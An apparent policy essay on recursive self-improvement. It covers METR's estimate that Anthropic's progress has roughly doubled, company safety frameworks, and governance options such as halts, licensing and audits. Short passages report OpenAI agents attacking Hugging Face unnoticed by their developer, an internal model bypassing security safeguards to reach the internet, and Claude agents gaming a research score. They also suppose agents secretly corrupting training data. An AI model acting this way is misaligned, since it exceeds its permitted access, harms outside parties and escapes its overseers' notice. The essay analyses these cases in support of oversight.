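Ginns and colleagues reject a moratorium because it would work only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction joined and somebody could verify compliance, and they don't expect such an agreement. Their objection is strong. If every leading developer stopped except one that was six months behind, that developer might catch up in six months and then take the lead. The halt would then have delayed progress at the frontier by half a year, and the developer least willing to stop would have the most advanced AI.

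IDAIS and Aguirre would both use access to markets to get holdouts to join. A company that earns much of its revenue abroad would find exclusion expensive. The threat would matter much less to a military laboratory, or to a company that kept its best models for internal use. Supporters can also point out that a treaty could start without every country, because the United States and China are home to most of the leading developers. That would simplify the negotiation, but neither of those two governments has agreed to a treaty.

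Countries are more likely to agree to a ban on closed loops than to a complete halt, because each could continue to use AI in research and would give up only the speed it gained by removing people. Xi already says that AI should stay under human control. But the longer human approval takes, the more a country could gain by secretly skipping it, so even the narrower ban would need the verification that Ginns and colleagues find missing.

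Companies that tried to halt without governments would also take a legal risk. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a lawsuit in which AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. A law that required the same restraint would remove much of this risk, because the companies would be obeying a government instead of making a deal with their rivals.

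### When a halt would end

Brakel's limit would last until researchers had made recursive self-improvement safe, but he doesn't say who would decide that or what evidence would be enough. Some of that research might involve studying systems that improve themselves, which a strict halt would forbid. Defenders of a halt could support an exception for experiments on weak models in isolated facilities, but the results might not apply to stronger models.

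Chipmakers could also keep producing chips during a halt. If the halt collapsed after two years, developers could use all the accumulated computing power at once, and progress might be more sudden than if they had never stopped. The Beijing red line largely avoids this problem because it would let people keep building better models with AI's help and would not need an end date.

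## How fast AI is speeding up AI research, and how dangerous that is

The four positions differ first on whether AI research is dangerous enough to justify compelling companies to do anything. Someone who thinks AI speeds up this research only slightly can reasonably let the companies manage it themselves, while someone who expects each generation of AI to arrive sooner than the last has more reason to want licensing or a ban. Until late 2026, nearly all the evidence on how much AI speeds up the research came from the companies.

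### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on it for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 members of staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

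METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that METR's conclusion was limited to well-specified tasks.

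The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions in the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it thought most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do. Not everyone on the team agreed on a doubling, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

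METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the causes add up, Anthropic without AI would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but it thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

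Anthropic's AI still does most of this as an assistant. METR found that it could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life".

The share credited to AI is the most important figure for judging recursive self-improvement and the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

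When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's agreement adds only weak support for the conclusions, because the company is preparing to sell shares and investors may find rapid progress attractive.

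### What the other figures measure

Most of Anthropic's figures are much higher than METR's estimate, because they measure how much work staff get done, not how fast the models improve. METR (2026) also surveyed people who use AI tools at work.

| What people measured | Result | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | More code is not proportionally more research | Anthropic |
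| Research staff's estimates of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times | Self-reports tend to be too high | Anthropic |
| Informal staff polls on their own work, October 2026 | 12 times | Staff voted with emoji in a chat program | Brinsa |
| Speed of a small training program after Claude had rewritten it, April 2026 | 52 times | People fixed the goal and the score in advance | Anthropic |
| Value of work done with AI tools, by users' own estimates | 1.4 to 2 times | Self-reports again | METR |
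| Growth in the length of task that AI can reliably finish | Doubling every 4 months instead of 7 | Tasks with clear answers | Anthropic |

Developers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up have been unreliable. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) now thinks that AI probably speeds developers up, but it has only weak evidence for how much, because it had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

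Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the code figure. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, eight times as much of it implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the staff's fourfold estimate literally, to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical employees could instead work four hours for every hour that passed. It considers a gain that large very unlikely.

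AI can speed up a company's staff much more than it speeds up the company's research. Suppose that half the time in a research project goes to people's work and half to waiting for experiments. If AI makes people 12 times as fast and the experiments take as long as before, the project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asking how much faster staff must be if the company's pace of progress has doubled. Capability depends on computing power as well as better methods. *From AGI to ASI* roughly estimates that, across the industry, better and more plentiful hardware multiplies computing power by 3.75 each year and better methods triple what developers get out of it, for a combined 11-fold gain. To double the pace, a developer has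 to make two years' gain, about 127-fold, in one year. If hardware grows as before, better methods must supply a 34-fold gain, which would normally take 3.2 years.

Cotra uses a speedup in methods of two to three times. If staff and experiments contribute equally, doubling the staff's speed multiplies the rate of discovery by only √2, so staff must be four to nine times as fast to produce that speedup. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the required staff speedup at about ten times. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but both numbers are rough, and she chose the equal weighting for simplicity.

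Most of these figures concern carrying out research. Anthropic thinks people are still better at deciding what to investigate, so tests of research judgement are especially useful. Anthropic ran one on 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the researcher 64 percent of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude that had been shown how the work turned out. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better, which favours the model. The improvement over time is more informative than the score itself, and the company's best model in November 2025 had scored 51 percent. The test covers only next steps, which are much easier to score than decisions about what a company should study for a year.

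OpenAI published data on AI's contribution to AI research in its GPT-5.6 documentation, which METR (2026) lists among the useful recent disclosures. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI system able to work as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are statements of intent, and METR's assessment of Anthropic cannot show how close OpenAI is to achieving them.

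### Whether Anthropic had crossed a warning threshold

Anthropic also publishes risk reports arguing that its models are safe enough to use. In its February 2026 report, the company argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed with that argument's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also noted that Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that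 the public could not see.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests had found the model incapable of the necessary research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. This evidence was good enough for a model that outsiders could test, but if a company used a model only internally, there would be no such tests or reports unless the company allowed them.

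Anthropic's next report, in August, covered the period up to 15 July. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as "low". But its best tests had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

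The private version of the report, which METR saw, was less definite. Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had said the factor was roughly two.

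METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also said that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety framework also uses a factor of two to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets this threshold if its overall progress is, or seems about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company already has.

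Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can say exactly when Anthropic reached a factor of two. The company had to judge a borderline case about itself, and it left most of its doubt out of the public version of the August report. Even if both the public and private versions were honest, the difference between them is a strong argument for compulsory outside checks.

### When acceleration sustains itself

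METR's estimate compares two speeds, so it doesn't show that progress will keep getting faster. A company might double its pace once and then stay at that pace. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions progress would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding people and computing power.

Let *A* stand for the capability of AI and *L* for the amount of research effort. In a standard economic model of research, the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to

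L^λ × A^(−β).

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder as AI improves. If AI does the research, effort rises in step with capability. Replacing *L* with *A* gives a growth rate proportional to

A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger, even though AI does all the work.

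For example, suppose β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If λ is 0.4, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long, so progress slows. Starting from a first doubling of six months, the first three doublings take about 17 months in the accelerating case and 19 in the slowing one. It would be hard to tell the two cases apart using test scores, given how uncertain METR's estimate is. The difference is obvious after ten doublings, which take 3.7 years in the accelerating case and 7 in the slowing one.

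In industries from farming to semiconductors, researchers have needed ever more effort to maintain steady progress, so discoveries tend to get harder. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate roughly whether AI can compensate. By their estimate, acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports suggest that the actual gain since coding agents appeared has been about 9 percent.

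By that estimate, AI is speeding up research, but the acceleration does not yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the data and the model are very uncertain and that the 9 percent figure has been rising. They published the estimate in September, before METR's assessment, and list data that companies could release to improve it. Cunningham, Kwa and Cotra all work at METR, so much of the public analysis depends on one organisation.

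Others expect much faster change. Cotra argues that simply extrapolating METR's findings would give superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a similar extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also points out that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast was too low, and current forecasts might be too.

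These extrapolations are a good reason to prepare for the possibility, but weak evidence that it will happen. One reason for doubt comes from Cotra's own argument, in which the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would slow again.

The time needed to build each model also limits how fast AI can speed up AI research. A better method cannot fully help with the next round of research until a new model uses it. Burtsev shows that when his ratio R is above 1, a company cannot amplify its gains arbitrarily fast by doing more research unless it also shortens the cycle from one model to the next. If R is 1.2 and each cycle takes three months, the effect of an improvement takes nearly a year to double.

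### Computing power, experiments and research that is hard to check

A shortage of computing power can keep acceleration from sustaining itself. AI may propose a thousand good experiments, but a company with enough chips for a hundred can't run the rest. In the earlier example, such a shortage might reduce λ from 0.6 to 0.4, and the doublings would then get slower instead of faster.

Economists have not settled how much limited computing power would slow AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. In one version of their model, labour replaces it easily, so AI researchers could keep making progress with a fixed supply of chips. In another, which assumes that experiments must grow as the best models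 grow, labour can hardly replace computing power at all. The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion.

Time limits AI research separately from the number of chips. If researchers need to see how a model behaves after three weeks of training, they can train many models at once, but they still have to wait three weeks. AI can help by using smaller experiments to predict the results, as long as what works in a small model also works in a large one.

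In an April 2026 demonstration, Anthropic had Claude agents study how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The company scored the work by how much of the gap between the two models' performance each team closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, after 800 cumulative hours of work and $18,000 of computing, but their result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents were extremely good at raising the score people had defined, but that score turned out to be an imperfect measure of what people wanted.

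Research is hardest to automate when nobody can check the answer quickly. A company can quickly test a faster program, but it may need months to learn whether a new research direction was wise. METR's evidence is strongest for work that can be checked quickly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is uncertain whether the findings apply to more complex work. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI improves much more on research tests than on the broader tasks that the economy values.

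None of these limits is certain to stop the process. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, though Anthropic redacted the details. Cunningham and Whitfill wrote in their note on the economic model that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. A regulator therefore shouldn't count on a shortage of chips to keep research slow.

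### From speed to danger

The speed of AI research doesn't by itself determine how dangerous it is. On the same day, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. A model's danger depends on what it can do, whether it pursues goals its makers did not intend, what systems it can reach, and whether anyone would notice and stop it. A company could lose control of a model even if it had developed it slowly.

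Speed does make it harder to keep up with each of these questions. Suppose a safety team needs six weeks to test a new model. If a new model arrives every 12 weeks, the team has six weeks to spare. If one arrives every three weeks, the team is always testing two models at once, and a newer model arrives before it finishes testing each one. The company then has to hire more testers, test less or slow down. Hiring works only if the company can find people who understand the models.

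AI might also speed up safety work. Anthropic found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. But much safety research is hard to check. If AI doubles the speed of a company's research that has clear scores but helps only a little with judging whether a model is trustworthy, the company will fall further behind on safety even though both kinds of work get faster.

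In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company became less sure of its models' safety while it was improving them unusually fast, although this does not establish that faster research caused the higher risk.

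Even a modest case that faster AI research is dangerous is enough to justify requiring disclosure and audits, because an audit costs little and lets the research continue. Research at a leading company has probably sped up a lot, AI is probably the main reason, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence. That seems to be enough to justify making companies show their evidence to someone independent.

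The evidence is less decisive for licensing, which can delay useful work. Nobody has shown that today's automated research is likely to cause a catastrophe, so the case for licensing depends on how far ahead governments need to act. If progress continues at twice its old speed, a law that takes two years to prepare will come after as much progress as four years used to bring. Supporters of licensing can therefore reasonably want the legal power in place before the danger is proven. A ban on closed loops needs even stronger evidence, because its supporters argue that research could become too fast for anyone to supervise. The best current estimate puts the feedback below the level at which acceleration sustains itself.

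### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of the attack only from the victim. This is evidence that leading developers don't always know what their systems are doing.

The agents were not improving themselves, so the same failure could have happened at a company whose research had never accelerated. A law aimed only at automated AI research might not have prevented it, but better monitoring of agents might have. One attack is also not enough to show how often agents get out of control, or whether a more capable system could resist attempts to stop it.

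Cotra considers METR's assessment much more important than the attack as evidence about AI risk, because it changes how soon she expects far more powerful systems. The attack may matter just as much for oversight. Suppose a company takes four days to discover that its agents are misbehaving. If its research runs twice as fast as before, it will have done what used to be eight days of work by then, and other agents may already have built on the results.

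Research inside a company may also give less warning when agents misbehave. Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking its systems and had good reason to complain. If agents instead corrupted the training data for OpenAI's next model, there would be no outside victim to notice and alert the company.

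## How well companies have restrained themselves

If nobody outside a company would notice that its agents had corrupted its training data, the company's own checks have to catch it. Supporters of private governance think those checks are good enough. Companies will readily keep promises that don't constrain them, so the best evidence comes from cases where a check got in the way of something the company wanted.

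### Boards and trusts

OpenAI was once controlled by a nonprofit whose board investors could not vote out. The board's stated duty was to humanity. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also had money at stake in a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

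The directors were probably not trying to stop dangerous research. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused it. But a board that did want to stop a training run would need the same employees and investors to accept its decision, and in 2023 they refused to accept the dismissal.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted that the nonprofit's safety committee keep the power to halt model releases. This is a stronger check than the old board, partly because two public officials demanded it, but the committee's power doesn't cover internal research.

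The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust therefore protects the company's mission from a few impatient investors, but it could not stop nearly all the shareholders acting together.

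### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

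On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but added that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

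Anthropic's old promise had been weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. At first, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger levels without equivalent protection.

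Other companies have also changed their frameworks, in both directions.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Widened the escape clause | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring protection against theft by staff who already had access to systems that process its models | Looser |
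| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the commitment to pause | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promised a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models | Tighter |

The February change that matters most for recursive self-improvement received little attention. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a single, higher threshold, set at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic now recommends to the whole industry that any company crossing this threshold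 make a strong argument for safety. Its own commitments at that level include keeping logs of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for problems, and publishing a risk report that at least one outside expert reviews.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a stricter response at a much higher threshold. If AI let the company make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasted for several months, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had reached the threshold.

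Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's change but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break under pressure. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that outsiders who follow the company closely commonly take a harsher view, that Anthropic simply broke its commitments.

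Both views are reasons not to rely on frameworks alone. If Williams and Freund are right, a company can't credibly promise to stop while its rivals continue. Anthropic more or less agrees, and wrote in the new policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic had replaced the new policy three more times by the end of May.

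### Safety teams

A safety team knows its company's models better than any outsider, but it depends on management for staff, computing power and a say in decisions. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control superintelligent AI. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

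David Robinson made a similar complaint in 2026. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he announced his resignation and called the company's culture "broken". He argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

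Robinson is credible because he spent years writing down what OpenAI knew about its products' risks. But he is only one former employee, and colleagues who disagree with him have less reason to publish their views. Still, his diagnosis fits the attack on Hugging Face, which he mentioned. Trial and error works well when a company can repair the damage from each error, but it would be a poor way to run a closed loop, where one error might affect every later model.

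### Whistleblowing

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

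Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

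Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to "skip steps in the oversight process". He did not accuse the company of breaking its own rules, so his resignation is better evidence of what insiders worry about than of misconduct. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received his first shares. A colleague with several years' worth of shares would have far more to lose by angering the company.

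Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed it. Anthropic now lets staff anonymously report breaches of its safety policy. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

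These channels are most useful when a company has broken a clear rule. Under Anthropic's old policy, an employee who saw the company continue without adequate safeguards could have reported a breach. Under the new one, Anthropic can continue if it explains its reasons in a risk report, so the same employee would have weaker grounds for a complaint.

Confidentiality may also keep people quiet. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company may have had good grounds, but outsiders can't tell. Either way, the dismissals may make other staff more cautious about talking to outsiders.

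### Promises to governments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised governments that they would set thresholds for severe risk and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise was almost like a licensing condition, but no government had any way to enforce it. Anthropic's February 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that promise.

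Companies have kept some of their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on commitments they made to the Biden administration starting in July 2023. Based on public evidence, the average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17 percent. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, where publishing the details could help thieves. But a government can't rely on a promise if it can't tell whether the company is withholding details or has done nothing. The White House accord of September 2026 at least adds outside auditors, though each company chooses its own.

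### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic has since shown more restraint than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to other work, including alignment.

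*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. At least 93 percent of the six-week delay disappears in the model, mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff and existing AI models can keep improving their methods while they wait, then use the improvements when training starts. The project's model shows a larger effect if the company applies the 14-day waiting period to every new AI model, which would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

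These estimates are uncertain, and they measure only lost time. In six weeks, 100 people working on safety do more than 11 person-years of work. That could make the next model noticeably safer even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. Whether the model is safer depends on what those people work on, which the public can't see. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who may be able to check.

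OpenAI's training pause in September was less clearly voluntary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, links it to an internal model that had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. It is encouraging that OpenAI stopped, but it did so after this incident and when Florida was already suing it.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also admits that staying in the lead, which gives a company the most influence over its rivals' safety practices, speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's management decides how to balance that influence against the faster pace, and can change its mind without asking anyone outside the company.

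### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changes

Anthropic went public eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. It raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so even after the listing it doesn't have to put profit first. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. In a private company, they must own at least 2 percent of the shares, a stake worth $28 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are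 enough. Many more investors can therefore now sue Anthropic if they think it is neglecting its mission or their financial interests.

Directors will also feel pressure without a lawsuit. Anthropic must publish its results every quarter, and a late model may weaken them. Staff can watch the value of their shares every day. So far investors have not punished restraint. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning Amodei announced the delay, according to Reuters figures that Parekh cites. That is only one morning's trading, and investors may have been reacting to something else. A long delay that let OpenAI take the lead would test investors' patience much more.

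A stock market listing gives investors some power to enforce a company's safety promises, because they can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic would be taking a risk if it told investors that it follows a safety policy and then quietly ignored it. Its lawyers may respond by making its promises vaguer, like the safety goals in the February policy, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

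### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The obvious solution is for all the companies to slow down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace, rather than asking their employers to make a deal.

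Competition law is one reason to involve the government. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges are especially hostile when rivals agree to produce less, since customers then pay more or get less. A judge could see an agreement between AI companies to delay the release of better models in much the same way.

Good intentions may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978. The justices reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend their agreement by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making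 a similar argument.

When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Users of their products have already sued, alleging an illegal deal. The companies can reply that each chief executive was only giving an opinion, and a court may accept that. A more detailed agreement, with dates and limits the companies could check, would slow AI more effectively but would be harder to defend in court.

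Rivals still have some options that carry less legal risk. They can share safety research. They can also jointly ask the government for a new law, and courts generally protect such requests. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve certain voluntary agreements between companies, which gives them a defence against competition lawsuits. But sharing safety research does not change the pace of research, and the other two options need the government to act.

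### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

Robinson wants frontier developers to be as careful as nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). The American nuclear industry is also the best example of companies policing themselves successfully.

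In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch the operators at work and know from their own plants what good practice looks like. INPO then grades the plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so a bad grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of his peers. An insurer that the companies jointly own also charges less for well-run plants.

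Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes the failing Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, and the owner did little about it. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the executives' recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top two executives soon left. INPO had seen the problem first, but its criticism had much more effect once the NRC had closed the plant.

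AI companies share some of the conditions that made INPO work.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
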